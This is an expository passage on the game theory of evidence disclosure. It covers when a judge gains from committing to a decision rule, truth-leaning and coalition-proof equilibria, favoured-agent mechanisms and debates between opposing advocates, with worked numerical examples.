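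Ties complicate the argument, because even a tiny chance that the judge departs from the rule can sway an advocate who has several equally good replies. The theorem therefore assumes that the judge does equally well whichever of those replies the advocate chooses. A game in which the advocate must choose one of them, while the judge may respond in any way, has an equilibrium. If the judge's strategy in that equilibrium did better than the original rule against the advocate's reply, the judge could mix a little of that strategy into the rule. The advocate would have no reason to switch, since its reply is among the best against the rule and is the best of those against that strategy. The judge would again have improved on the best rule, which is impossible. The original rule is therefore a best response to the advocate's reply, and the two form a Nash equilibrium without commitment.

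The assumption about ties holds whenever the best rule contains no lotteries and every type strictly prefers higher responses. All of a type's best replies then lead to the same response, so the judge is indifferent among them. With two responses, the assumption holds even for rules with lotteries, because all of a type's best replies give it the same chance of acceptance. With three or more, an advocate may be indifferent between a middle response and a lottery over the extreme ones, while the judge strongly prefers one to the other. Concavity prevents this by making lotteries unnecessary.

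Lipman gives an example in which the shape of the judge's payoff is decisive. There are a thousand types, with values from 1 to 1,000. The type worth 1,000 has no evidence and is twice as likely as any other. Every other type can prove its value or stay silent. The judge cares only about matching the value exactly. Without commitment, it responds to silence with 1,000, the most likely value whichever other types stay silent. Every type therefore stays silent, and the judge is right with probability 2/1001. If it commits to responding to silence with 0, every type with evidence shows it, and the judge is right with probability 999/1001. It can do slightly better by responding to silence with 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise. Silence then yields 1 on average, so no type with evidence gains by withholding it.

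A judge who minimises squared error gains nothing from commitment in the same situation. This judge responds to silence with about 61.76, and the types worth 1 to 61 stay silent. Responding with 0 would again lead every type with evidence to present it, but the type without evidence, which is worth 1,000, would also receive 0, and the expected squared error would rise from about 1,835 to 1,998.

### The theorem behind the dean's result

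Sher's result leaves open which equilibrium gives the judge as much as commitment would. The theorem that Hart and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017 identifies that equilibrium, under these assumptions:

- The judge's response is a number, and every type wants it to be as high as possible.
- Whatever the judge believes about the advocate's type, its expected payoff has a single peak. It rises up to one ideal response and falls from there on.
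- Every type can reveal all its evidence. If one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can pass for the third as well.
- There are finitely many types, and the rule gives one definite response to each presentation.

The assumption about evidence amounts to normality, and it holds whenever an advocate can show any part of what it has. The assumption about peaks has to hold for every belief because averaging payoffs across types can create new peaks. In one of Hart and colleagues' examples, the judge can give any response from −2 to 2. Its payoffs at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8 for one type, and 8, 7, 4, 3 and 0 for the other. Each type's payoffs have a single peak, but a judge who thinks the types equally likely has expected payoffs of 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, which have two peaks.

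Payoffs always pass this test if each is strictly concave and has a peak. The judge may therefore mind a response that is too high more than one that is too low, or care more about accuracy for some types than for others. Some payoffs that are not concave also pass. The assumption implies that if the judge merges two groups of types, its ideal response to the merged group lies between its ideal responses to the two, and this is the property the proof uses.

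### Truth-leaning equilibrium

Hart and colleagues compare the best committed rule with a truth-leaning equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium with two further properties:

- If revealing all its evidence is among an advocate's best choices, the advocate does so.
- If the judge sees a presentation that no type was expected to make, it takes the evidence at face value, as everything the advocate has.

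To see what the condition on the advocate does, consider three equally likely types and a judge who minimises squared error.

| Value | Evidence | Truth-leaning equilibrium | Worse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Shows nothing, gets 0 | Shows nothing, gets 2 |
| 2 | A favourable and an unfavourable document | Shows the favourable one, gets 3 | Shows the favourable one, gets 2 |
| 4 | The favourable document | Shows it, gets 3 | Shows nothing, gets 2 |

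In the worse equilibrium, the best type, worth 4, does not show its document. Only the type worth 2 shows the favourable document, so showing it earns 2. The types worth 0 and 4 stay silent, so silence also earns 2, and the best type would gain nothing by showing the document. The judge's expected squared error is 8/3, the same as if it had ignored the evidence. In the truth-leaning equilibrium the error is 2/3, and no rule the judge could commit to has a lower one.

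The judge's beliefs in the worse equilibrium are all reasonable, and the equilibrium depends only on the best type being indifferent about showing its document. If that type shows the document whenever doing so leaves it no worse off, the document becomes worth more than 2 and silence becomes worth 0.

The condition on the judge rules out a different kind of bad equilibrium, such as the one in which no professor shows any evidence because the dean would suspect anyone who showed good evidence of hiding bad evidence. A dean who takes good evidence at face value pays 102 for it, far more than the 60 every professor gets in that equilibrium, so professors with good evidence show it.

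Instead of taking an unexpected presentation at face value, a more neutral judge would consider every type able to make it, in proportion to how common each type is. That would be enough in the professors' case, but Hart and colleagues show that it fails in general. Suppose four equally likely types are worth 0, 3, 10 and 11. The type worth 3 has no evidence, the type worth 10 has document A, the type worth 11 has document B, and the type worth 0 has both. If everyone stays silent, the judge pays the average, 6. A neutral judge who sees document A thinks it equally likely to come from the type worth 10 or the type worth 0, and pays 5. For the same reason, the judge pays 5.5 for document B, so everyone stays silent. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, the types worth 10 and 11 show their documents, and the type worth 0 shows A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7. The judge then pays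 7 for either document and 3 for silence, and the expected squared error falls from 21.5 to 18.5.

Hart and colleagues justify both conditions by slightly disturbing the game. The advocate gets a tiny bonus for revealing everything, and with some tiny probability reveals everything anyway, perhaps by attaching a document by mistake. A truth-leaning equilibrium is the limit of the disturbed game's equilibria as the bonus and the probability shrink to zero. This explains why the judge should take an unexpected presentation at face value. Suppose an advocate with exactly that evidence would rather show only part of it. Anyone else able to present the same evidence could also show only that part and would prefer to, so the presentation must have come from an advocate who revealed everything by accident.

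Under squared error, the advocate does equally well on average in the truth-leaning equilibrium as in any other. The judge's average response always equals the average value, which is 2 in the example with three types. The equilibria differ only in the response each type receives.

A legal system can also make honesty slightly more attractive instead of committing to particular responses. Hart and colleagues point to England's Criminal Justice and Public Order Act of 1994, under which suspects are warned that it may harm their defence to rely in court on something they did not mention when questioned. A suspect who reveals only part of the truth therefore takes a risk that full disclosure would avoid.

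### Why no committed rule does better

By the theorem, the response a given type receives is the same in every truth-leaning equilibrium and under the best committed rule. The proof goes pool by pool, where a pool is all the types that make a given presentation.

1. Each pool contains an honest type, for which the presentation is the whole truth. Anyone imitating this type has all of its options. If the presentation is the best choice for the imitator, it is also the best choice for the honest type, which therefore makes it.
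2. Each imitator is worth less than it gets. It could have revealed all its own evidence, and a judge taking that at face value would have paid exactly what the imitator is worth. It chose to imitate because imitation pays more.
3. No committed rule treats the pool better. Since the imitators can pass for the honest type, any rule must pay them at least as much as it pays that type. Under the best such rule, consider the members who get the lowest pay, who must include the honest type. The judge could move their pay slightly up or down, so it must already be ideal for them as a group. This group leaves out only imitators, who are worth less than the pool's pay, so its ideal pay is at least as high as the whole pool's. A rule that separates the pool therefore pays every imitator at least what the equilibrium pays, and some of them more, although all of them were overpaid already. Paying everyone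 the pool's ideal is better.
4. The equilibrium therefore treats each pool at least as well as any rule could. This is true even of rules that ignore imitation between pools. The equilibrium responses respect those limits too, so no rule does better overall.

The assumption about evidence matters mainly for finding the right equilibrium. Suppose the types are worth 0, 2 and 4, but the type worth 4 cannot prove its type and can only pass for one of the others. If it joins the type worth 2, the judge does as well as with commitment. If it joins the type worth 0, everyone gets 2 and the judge does worse. A preference for telling the whole truth cannot help select the better equilibrium here, because the type worth 4 cannot tell the whole truth.

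Hart and colleagues deal with lotteries in a companion paper, *Evidence Games with Randomized Rewards* (2016). If the advocate cares only about the average reward and the judge's payoffs are concave, lotteries make no difference, because the judge can replace each one with its average. Otherwise, it is not enough for the judge's payoffs to have a single peak over non-random responses, as the dean's coin toss shows. The companion paper replaces this condition with a stricter one that accounts for how the advocate ranks lotteries. It also gives a direct proof that starts from the best committed rule and builds a truth-leaning equilibrium that produces it. The proof uses a 1974 extension of Hall's marriage theorem, which gives the conditions under which everyone in one group can find an acceptable partner in another.

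### When the judge has only a few responses

Truth-leaning equilibria always exist when the judge's response can be any number, but Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, found that they may not exist when the judge has only finitely many responses. In the paper's example, a manufacturer asks the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an aircraft design, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of this with probability 2/3, and it can show or hide that evidence. The FAA gains 1 by approving a good design, loses 2 by approving a bad one, and gets 0 if it rejects. It therefore approves only if it thinks the design is good with probability at least 2/3.

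Let p be the probability that a manufacturer with bad evidence hides it. When the FAA sees no evidence, it believes that the design is good with probability

μ = 3 / (4 + 2p)

If manufacturers always show bad evidence, μ is 3/4 and the FAA approves designs when it sees no evidence, so manufacturers would rather hide theirs. If they always hide it, μ is 1/2 and the FAA rejects every design. A truth-leaning manufacturer then shows bad evidence, since it loses nothing by doing so, and this brings μ back to 3/4. In every equilibrium, the FAA rejects all designs and manufacturers hide bad evidence at least a quarter of the time even though they would lose nothing by showing it, so no equilibrium is truth-leaning.

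The method of picking an equilibrium fails in this example, but the FAA still gains nothing from commitment. A committed FAA must treat silence at least as harshly as bad evidence, or manufacturers will hide the bad evidence. Approving good and bad designs alike loses 1/2 on average, so the FAA can do no better than reject everything, as it already does without commitment.

Jiang studies two replacements, which give the same decision here but different behaviour by manufacturers. The first adds a little uncertainty about the FAA's preferences. Silence then has a small chance of success, so manufacturers always hide bad evidence. An equilibrium of this kind always exists. The second gives manufacturers a tiny reward for honesty, and as that reward shrinks to zero, the share of the time they hide bad evidence approaches a quarter. When the response can be any number, as Hart and colleagues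 assume, these differences disappear.

An unlimited supply of evidence is less of a problem. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund manager who can omit the earliest weeks of a trading record but cannot select among the later ones. Investors never know how much is missing. They still follow the same strategy in every truth-leaning equilibrium, and such equilibria exist in a broad class of these games.

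Less obviously, managers may show poor early weeks that they could have cut. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would judge an empty record very harshly. A manager with only slightly more bad weeks than good ones would then do better to show them all. In equilibrium, managers therefore split among several records, some of which look worse than necessary, and investors respond to all these records in the same way.

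### What groups of types would agree to

Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, choose among equilibria without assuming any preference for honesty. They call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group of types could gain by announcing a joint change of behaviour. For a group to rule out an equilibrium, its members must be the only types able and willing to join, and all of them must gain once the judge correctly understands who they are.

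In the table of three types, the types worth 2 and 4 could announce that they will both show the favourable document. No other type has it, so the judge would give them 3 instead of 2, and the worse equilibrium is therefore not coalition-proof. Likewise, the professors with good evidence could break up the equilibrium in which everyone stays silent, because they are worth 90 on average but get 60 in that equilibrium.

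Gieczewski and Titova prove that every truth-leaning outcome in an evidence game is coalition-proof. They also show that the coalition-proof way of dividing the types into pools is essentially unique unless two pools earn the same amount. The best equilibrium for the judge is therefore also the one that survives when advocates act together in their own interests. This makes the theorem more persuasive, because it no longer depends on advocates liking the truth or on a convention that favours the judge.

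The agreement does not extend to all disclosure games. In another of their examples, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit a voter better, and can prove it or say nothing. The two cases are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent, who wants only to be re-elected. In the voter's best equilibria, the voter would take silence as a strong sign of one particular case, and so never re-elects the incumbent and always learns the truth. But the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases, and could tell the voter so. If the voter accepts this, silence reveals nothing and the voter re-elects the incumbent, which is the only coalition-proof outcome.

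This is not an evidence game in Hart and colleagues' sense, because the voter's response to a mixture of the two states does not lie between the responses to each. The incumbent loses if the voter is certain of either state, but wins if the voter is uncertain. With commitment, the voter could threaten to elect a challenger after silence, and so get a payoff of 1. That is the same as in the voter's best equilibrium, but 0.1 more than in the coalition-proof one.

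### Commitment when the worst equilibrium is possible

A cautious judge might compare rules by the worst equilibrium each could lead to. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, does so for a judge who hears only cheap talk. The judge announces a plan and a probability that the plan will bind it. If the plan does not bind, the judge responds freely, given its beliefs. The advocate always wants a higher response, whatever its type. Iakovlev leaves out equilibria in which every type sends the same message, because no plan can eliminate them.

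Full commitment then guarantees the judge no more than it would get with no information. Every type can send every message, so all the messages that advocates use must reward them equally. The advocate is therefore indifferent between them and may choose in a way that reveals nothing. A fully committed judge must still respond to each message as planned, whatever the messages have come to mean.

Partial commitment can force the messages to be informative. Suppose there are two types, low and high, and an uncommitted judge would respond with 0 if sure of the low type and with 1 if sure of the high type. The judge announces that with probability 1/2 it will respond to the message "low" with 0 and to "high" with 1. If advocates use both messages, the two must be equally rewarding. Writing r for the judge's free response to each message, this means

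½ × 0 + ½ × r(low) = ½ × 1 + ½ × r(high)

so r(low) must exceed r(high) by 1. That is possible only if the judge is sure that "low" comes from the high type and "high" from the low type. The messages are exactly reversed, but they reveal everything.

This simple plan extracts information but uses it badly, because half of the time the judge gives each type exactly the wrong response. If the types are equally likely and the judge minimises squared error, the judge loses 1/2 on average, compared with 1/4 if it ignores the advocate. Iakovlev's best plan also has only two messages, but it binds the judge most of the time and occasionally allows discretion. He compares the plan to an automated system and the discretion to human review.

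With cheap talk, every type of advocate gets the same expected payoff. If the judge's payoff is a concave transformation of the advocate's, as Sher's condition requires, the judge would do at least as well by giving every type the certain response with that payoff, which requires no information. Partial commitment can therefore help only where this condition fails. For example, the judge may be able to give one type a gamble and another a certain response. The advocate likes both equally, but the judge prefers the gamble for the first type and the certain response for the second.

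In an evidence game, full commitment does not have the weakness that Iakovlev identifies. Some types cannot make some presentations, so different types can get different rewards. Under a rule without lotteries, each type gets the highest response it can reach, and Hart and colleagues note that the payoffs do not depend on how the advocate breaks ties. A judge facing the three types in the table can guarantee an expected squared error of 2/3 by committing to respond with 3 to the favourable document alone, 2 to both documents and 0 to silence. Without commitment, the judge would give the same responses in the truth-leaning equilibrium, but its error would be 8/3 in the worse equilibrium. Commitment therefore reduces the expected error by 2 if the judge would otherwise be stuck in the worse equilibrium, but does not reduce it if the judge can count on the best one.

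## Does the result hold when several advocates each know different facts?

Advocates often compete for the same decision, as when several departments ask a dean for one new post or several cities ask a government for one new hospital. In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) proved that the judge gains nothing from commitment in a broad class of such problems. This holds even though the judge could make its treatment of one advocate depend on what another presents, which might seem to make commitment more useful.

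### One post and two candidates

Suppose the professor in Hart and colleagues' example wants a post instead of a salary, and competes with a rival whom the dean knows to be worth 55. As before, the professor is worth 90 with good evidence (probability 0.25), 60 with none (0.5) and 30 with bad evidence (0.25). The dean wants to hire whichever candidate is worth more.

Without commitment, professors with bad evidence hide it, so a silent professor is worth 50 on average, as in the salary negotiation. That is less than 55, so the dean hires a professor who shows good evidence and otherwise hires the rival.

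| Policy | Good evidence | No evidence | Bad evidence | Expected value of the person hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a silent professor | Professor | Professor | Professor | 60 |
| Respond ex post | Professor | Rival | Rival | 63.75 |
| Decide with full information | Professor | Professor | Rival | 66.25 |

The dean would like to hire professors who really have no evidence, since they are worth 5 more than the rival. But a professor with bad evidence can always pass for one of them. Let p be the probability that a professor with no evidence gets the post under some rule, and q the probability that a professor with bad evidence does. If the rule always gives the post to a professor who shows good evidence, the expected value of the person hired is

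63.75 + 0.5 × 5p − 0.25 × 25q = 63.75 + 2.5p − 6.25q

Because of imitation, q cannot be lower than p, so the dean does best by setting both to zero. No committed rule, with or without lotteries, improves on 63.75, so none reaches 66.25.

In this equilibrium, a professor with bad evidence gains nothing by hiding it, because the rival gets the post either way. But if more than 60% of these professors showed their evidence, a silent professor would be worth more than 55. The dean would then hire silent professors, so a professor with bad evidence would again benefit from hiding it.

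### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Ben-Porath and colleagues allow any number of advocates, each with finitely many types. Their assumptions are:

- The advocates' types are independent, so learning about one advocate tells the judge nothing about another.
- Each advocate can prove facts only about itself, and can present all of its evidence at once (normality).
- An advocate's payoff depends only on the decision and its own type. Types of the same advocate differ at most in the direction of their preference, so that whatever some types want more of, the others want less of. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this simple type dependence.
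- The judge's payoff is a weighted sum over the advocates.

To write the last assumption as a formula, let uᵢ(a) measure how far decision a goes in the direction that advocate i cares about, and let vᵢ(tᵢ) be the weight that the judge would give to this if it knew the advocate's type tᵢ. The judge's payoff is

u₀(a) + Σ uᵢ(a)vᵢ(tᵢ)

where u₀(a) is a part that depends on the decision alone. If the judge is giving away a single good, uᵢ(a) is 1 when advocate i gets it and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ(tᵢ) is the value to the judge of giving it to that advocate. The weights can be negative, so the judge may want to deny some types what they want.

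The salary problem also fits. If the dean minimises squared error and the professor is worth β, her payoff from salary a is

−(a − β)² = −a² + 2aβ − β²

The dean can ignore the last term because her decision does not affect it. The remaining terms have the required form, with u₀(a) = −a², u(a) = a and a weight of 2β. The theorem also covers a manager who divides a budget among divisions, or who assigns a task that some employees want and others do not.

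Under these assumptions, Ben-Porath and colleagues reach three conclusions:

- The judge does not need commitment. The game without commitment has an equilibrium with the same outcome as a best committed rule.
- The judge does not need lotteries, since some best rule never uses one.
- The judge loses nothing by choosing a rule that is robust to what the advocates believe about each other. Under such a rule, each advocate does best by being honest and showing all its evidence, even if it knows the other advocates' types and presentations.

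Ben-Porath and colleagues therefore predict that a judge in this position would not pay to acquire the power to commit.

With a single advocate, the theorem overlaps with the earlier results but does not cover all of their cases. Sher's concavity condition requires the judge to be indifferent between any two responses that the advocate likes equally. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that their formula does not, because u₀(a) lets the judge care about features of the decision that do not matter to the advocate. But they assume normality, which Glazer and Rubinstein did not need when the judge could only accept or reject.

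### A separate game for each advocate

Ben-Porath and colleagues make the equilibrium easier to find by defining, for each advocate, an auxiliary game between that advocate and the judge alone. The advocate makes a claim and presents evidence, and the judge then chooses an estimate x of vᵢ. The judge's loss is the squared error (x − vᵢ)². Depending on its type, the advocate wants x to be as high or as low as possible.

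The professor is in the same position as in the salary negotiation. The dean would pay a professor who stays silent 50, and she also uses 50 as her estimate when she compares him with the rival's 55.

The full game has an equilibrium in which every advocate presents what it would present in its own auxiliary game, and the judge makes the best decision given the resulting estimates. When the judge is giving away one good, it gives the good to the advocate with the highest estimate. A higher estimate therefore never hurts an advocate who wants the good, whatever the other advocates do, although they affect whether it is enough to win.

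An auxiliary game may have several equilibria, and only some of them lead to the best outcome for the judge. As with one advocate, the result concerns the judge's best equilibrium.

### Why rewarding unfavourable evidence defeats its purpose

Commitment does not help the judge, even though it can persuade advocates to reveal things they would otherwise hide. To see why, consider all the types of one advocate that make the same presentation in an equilibrium without commitment. The judge treats them according to their average value.

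Suppose a type in this pool is worth more than the average. The judge would like to identify it and give it the good more often, and the type would like that too. If it had evidence to set itself apart, it would already have used it, so even a committed judge cannot identify it.

A type worth less than the average may well be hiding evidence. A committed judge can obtain this evidence by promising that anyone who shows it will get the good at least as often as those who stay silent. But the judge wants the evidence only to give this type the good less often. In the dean's case, q is the chance of getting the good that the dean promises in return for bad evidence, and q must be at least p.

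Committing in advance might be worthwhile if the judge could pay for evidence with something else. In *Supplement to "Mechanisms with Evidence"*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) give an example in which the judge pays cash and gains from commitment.

### The proof for a single good

The argument about pools explains why the obvious uses of commitment fail. The proof must also show that all other uses fail, including rules that set advocates against each other. The proof below is for a judge with one good to give away.

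1. Start with a best committed rule. For each type of each advocate, work out the overall probability of getting the good, averaged over what the other advocates might be. Put types of the same advocate in one group if their probabilities are equal. A type that can show everything another type can show must have at least as high a probability, or it would imitate the other.
2. Two types in a group may win against different opponents even though they win equally often. The judge can replace its responses to both with the average of the two, weighted by how common each type is. Because types are independent, this does not change any type's probability of winning, for this advocate or the others. The judge's expected payoff depends only on these probabilities and on what each type is worth, so it does not change either. To follow the rule, the judge therefore needs to know only which group each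 advocate's type belongs to.
3. Now let each advocate play its auxiliary game, but allow it to imitate only types in its own group. The judge then learns at least the group, which is all it needs to follow the best rule without having committed to it.
4. The judge may learn more than the group. Suppose it could use the extra information to do better than the rule. It could then commit to using this better response with a small probability and the original rule otherwise. Types that strictly preferred honesty would still prefer it if the probability were small enough. Within a group, a type that can imitate another has all of the other's options in the auxiliary game, so its estimate is at least as high and the better response gives it the good at least as often. All types would therefore remain honest, and the judge would do better than under the best rule, which is impossible. So following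 the rule is already the judge's best response.
5. Now let advocates imitate types outside their group. They can only reach groups that win less often. Since the best rule always gives the good to an advocate with the highest estimate, types in those groups cannot have higher estimates, and imitating them gains nothing. If an advocate presents evidence that nobody was expected to present, the judge assumes that it comes from the least valuable type able to present it, so this gains nothing either.

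The judge then gives the good to the advocate with the highest estimate and breaks ties in a fixed order, so it needs no lottery. The judge does as well as it would by committing to the best rule in advance, and each advocate has no reason to do anything but pursue a high estimate, whatever the others do.

Step 2 depends on simple type dependence. If all types of an advocate are indifferent between the same decisions, the judge can average its responses to two types without making either want to change its presentation. In standard contract theory, types differ in what they are indifferent between, and the principal uses this to separate them. The principal may give one type a worse contract than it would like, so that another type will not choose it. Once the principal knows the type, it would rather improve the contract, so it needs commitment. In the evidence problem, evidence separates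 the types, and it is equally available without commitment.

Commitment can help the judge even when all of an advocate's types rank the judge's responses in the same order. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart 2025) gives an example with one advocate, two types and three responses. The judge gains from commitment in this example because the types differ in how much they mind getting the middle response instead of the best one.

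### The favoured advocate

Under Dye evidence, as in the dean's problem, the best rule gives each advocate a separate cut-off if every advocate wants the good. The cut-off is the judge's estimate of that advocate after silence. Each advocate shows evidence only of a value above its cut-off, so the judge's estimate of that advocate is either the cut-off or a higher, proven value.

The favoured advocate is the one with the highest cut-off. If no other advocate proves a value above that cut-off, nobody else's estimate can exceed it, so the favoured advocate gets the good, even without proving anything. If another advocate does prove a higher value, the good goes to whoever proves the highest. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a favoured-agent mechanism.

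In the dean's problem, the rival's cut-off is 55 because the dean already knows the rival's value. The professor's cut-off is 50, so the rival is favoured, even though the professor is worth 60 on average. Whether an advocate is favoured depends on how suspicious their silence is. If only 10% of professors had evidence, a silent professor would be worth about 58. The professor would then be favoured and would always get the post, although the average professor would be worth no more than before.

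The rule works the same way when both candidates may have bad evidence to hide. Suppose the rival is like the professor but worth 10 more in each case: 100 with good evidence, 70 with none and 40 with bad evidence. The rival's cut-off is then 60. The professor gets the post only by showing good evidence when the rival has none to show. The person hired is worth 75.625 on average, compared with 78.125 under full information. The whole difference comes from one case, in which a rival worth 40 hides bad evidence and beats a professor worth 60 who has no evidence. This happens one time in eight, and the dean then hires someone worth 20 less.

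If the dean has several posts to fill, she gives them to the candidates with the highest estimates. Choosing someone for an unpleasant task, such as chairing a department, is the same problem, because being spared the task is a good that everyone else receives.

A similar rule is best when advocates have no evidence but the judge can pay to check their claims. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) point out in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* that the judge does need to commit in advance in that case.

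### The same decision after different presentations

By the theorem, the judge makes the same decisions with and without commitment, but the advocates may present different evidence. If the rival is worth 45 instead of 55, the professor, with a cut-off of 50, is favoured and always gets the post.

A committed dean can ask the professor to show everything and promise the post in return. A professor with bad evidence then shows it, and the dean must keep her promise to hire, even though she now knows that this professor is worth 30 and the rival 45.

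An uncommitted dean who saw the bad evidence would hire the rival, so the professor hides it. The dean then hires the silent professor, who is worth 50 on average. With or without commitment, the professor always gets the post and is worth 60 on average across all cases. Commitment brings out more evidence but does not improve the decision.

### When advocates want opposite things

Simple type dependence also covers cases where the judge does not know what the advocates want. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, a government decides whether to build a hospital, with the cost split equally among the residents. Each resident wants the hospital only if it is worth more to them than their share of the cost, and may have evidence of its value to them, such as records of a health condition. The government wants to build if the hospital's total value to the residents exceeds its cost.

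Cheap talk can be useful here. Suppose each resident's net benefit is equally likely to be 70, 10, −10 or −70, and half the residents at each level can prove their figure. A resident who proves nothing can still say whether they are for or against the hospital. Supporters want the government's estimate of their benefit to be high and opponents want it to be low, so neither gains by posing as the other.

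Supporters who can prove a benefit of 70 do so. Those who can prove only 10 keep quiet, so the government's estimate for a supporter without proof is (70 + 10 + 10)/3 = 30. By symmetry, its estimate for an opponent without proof is −30. One supporter who proves a benefit of 70 therefore outweighs two opponents who prove nothing.

In another equilibrium, the government ignores what residents say and counts anyone who shows no proof as zero. Supporters who can prove a benefit of 10 then do so, but the government can no longer tell silent supporters from silent opponents. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the judge never does worse in the equilibrium where it listens, so that equilibrium matches the best committed rule.

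Talk would be useless if the two sides' interests were opposed. Suppose a manager is choosing someone for a task, and the employees who want it tend to be worse at it. If the manager believed what employees said about wanting the task, those who wanted it would deny it and those who didn't would claim they did. The manager would therefore have to treat all employees without proof alike.

### What advocates know about each other

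Robustness matters in practice because a judge rarely knows what advocates believe about each other. It also means the order of speaking makes no difference. If the dean hears the candidates one after another in public, the later ones know what they have to beat, but each still wants the dean's estimate of them to be as high as possible, so none has a reason to present anything different.

Robustness is a stricter standard than two common tests of whether honesty is best for an advocate. The first test assumes that the advocate knows the others' types and that the others are honest. The second assumes that the advocate does not know their types, but requires honesty to be best whatever strategies they follow. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a rule can pass both tests without being robust. An advocate can claim to be one type while proving that it is another, which no honest advocate would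 do. Under the rule in their example, an advocate who sees another do this does best by contradicting itself too.

Robustness can fail even when commitment has no value. In one example, an advocate wants the good only if the other advocate is of a particular type. In another, the weight the judge gives one advocate depends on both advocates' types, so the same evidence may help or hurt the advocate who shows it. In both examples, advocates reveal everything when they are unsure about each other, and the judge gets its ideal outcome without commitment. But an advocate who knew enough about the other would hide its evidence.

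Their remaining example of this kind drops the assumption that types are independent. These numbers fit its conditions:

| Candidate A | Probability with B worth 2 | Probability with B worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 1, no evidence | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Worth 3, can prove it | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worth 5, no evidence | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The judge has one good to give away, and B cannot hide its value. If A is silent, the judge estimates A's value from B's. When B is worth 2, a silent A is almost certainly worth 1, so the judge chooses B. When B is worth 4, a silent A is almost certainly worth 5, so the judge chooses A. If A proves that it is worth 3, the judge chooses A when B is worth 2 and B when B is worth 4.

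An A worth 3 thinks that B is worth 2 with probability 3/4. It would win with probability 3/4 if it showed its evidence and only 1/4 if it stayed silent, so it shows the evidence. But if it knew that B was worth 4, it would stay silent and win.

The order of speaking now matters. If A speaks first, or both speak at once, A shows its evidence. If B speaks first and is worth 4, an A worth 3 keeps quiet. A silent A is then worth 4.76 on average, so the judge chooses A over B, even when A is worth only 3. A judge who suspects that the candidates' values are related should therefore hear A before B's value becomes public, or hear them separately.

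Ben-Porath and colleagues conclude that the judge in this example still does not need commitment. This is true for rules without lotteries, but a judge who commits to a lottery can do slightly better. Suppose the judge promises that an A who admits to being worth 1 will win with probability 1/69 if B is worth 2, and never if B is worth 4. An A worth 1 is almost sure that B is worth 2, so admitting it gives the same chance of winning as staying silent and winning whenever B is worth 4 (0.69 × 1/69 = 0.01). The other types of A prefer what they already have.

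The judge no longer gives the good to an A worth 1 when B is worth 4, which gains 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. But it occasionally chooses an A worth 1 over a B worth 2, which loses 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The net gain is 0.02. The judge needs commitment to obtain this gain, because once A has admitted to being worth 1, B is worth more in either case. The gain is possible only because A's own value affects what it expects B to be worth. When types are independent, all types of A have the same expectations about B's value, so the judge cannot use B to tell them apart.

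## Does commitment help when advocates know the same facts or share a bias?

Opponents in a dispute often know the same facts. A plaintiff and a defendant may both know how much damage an accident did, so their types are not independent and the theorem for independent types does not apply. The judge's potential gain from commitment then depends on how much the two sides can prove.

### Opponents who can prove the truth

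Suppose the plaintiff wants the highest possible award, the defendant wants the lowest, and either can prove the exact damage. The defendant would prove the true figure if the judge were going to award too much, and the plaintiff would prove it if the judge were going to award too little. The award is therefore correct in every equilibrium, so the judge gains nothing from commitment.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study when competition of this kind is enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise their condition, the judge learns the truth if, in every possible situation, some advocate wants the judge to know it. Opposition also makes the judge's task easier, because a judge facing two opponents could take everything at face value and rely on one of them to correct any mistake. With a single advocate, the judge has to be suspicious of silence,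 which requires knowing what the advocate wants and what evidence it could have shown. Competing advocates who share a bias do not protect a naive judge in this way, because if two plaintiffs both wanted a high award, neither would correct an overestimate.

*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that advocates need to prove surprisingly little if the judge knows that their preferences conflict. Lipman gives an example with two lawyers. Lawyer 1 wants high damages and has no evidence, while lawyer 2 wants low damages and can disprove any one false figure. Lawyer 1 names a figure first. Lawyer 2 then names his own and may disprove lawyer 1's. The judge accepts lawyer 1's figure unless lawyer 2 disproves it, in which case the judge accepts lawyer 2's.

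If lawyer 1 exaggerated, lawyer 2 would disprove the figure and name a very low one. Lawyer 1 therefore tells the truth, which lawyer 2 cannot disprove, and the judge always awards the right amount. The judge does not need commitment, but lawyer 1's honesty depends on how the judge would respond to a disproof, even though none happens. If the judge would award 50 after any disproof, lawyer 1 would exaggerate whenever the true damages were below 50. Announcing the rule could therefore help, as it could for the television producer.

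The order of speaking is essential here, and commitment cannot replace it. Suppose damages are 0, 1 or 2, awards cannot be negative, and the lawyers speak at the same time. When damages are 0, lawyer 2 can disprove 1 or 2 but not both. Suppose he sometimes disproves only 1. For the award always to be right, the judge must award 0 when lawyer 2 makes this presentation and lawyer 1 says what lawyer 1 says when damages are 2. Otherwise, lawyer 1 would say the same thing when damages are 0. But lawyer 2 can also make this presentation when damages are 2, and bring the award down to 0. The same problem arises if he disproves only 2, so no rule the judge could commit to always gives the right award.

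### A debate with time for two arguments

Time limits can prevent the judge from learning everything even when the advocates are opposed and fully informed. In the earlier example of the five facts, a single advocate had time to show only two. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask whether the judge would do better hearing one argument from each of two opposing advocates. Both advocates know all five facts, and each can point only to a fact in his own favour. The judge wants to side with whoever has the majority of the facts in his favour.

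| Procedure | Fewest possible errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One gives an argument and the other answers it | 3 |

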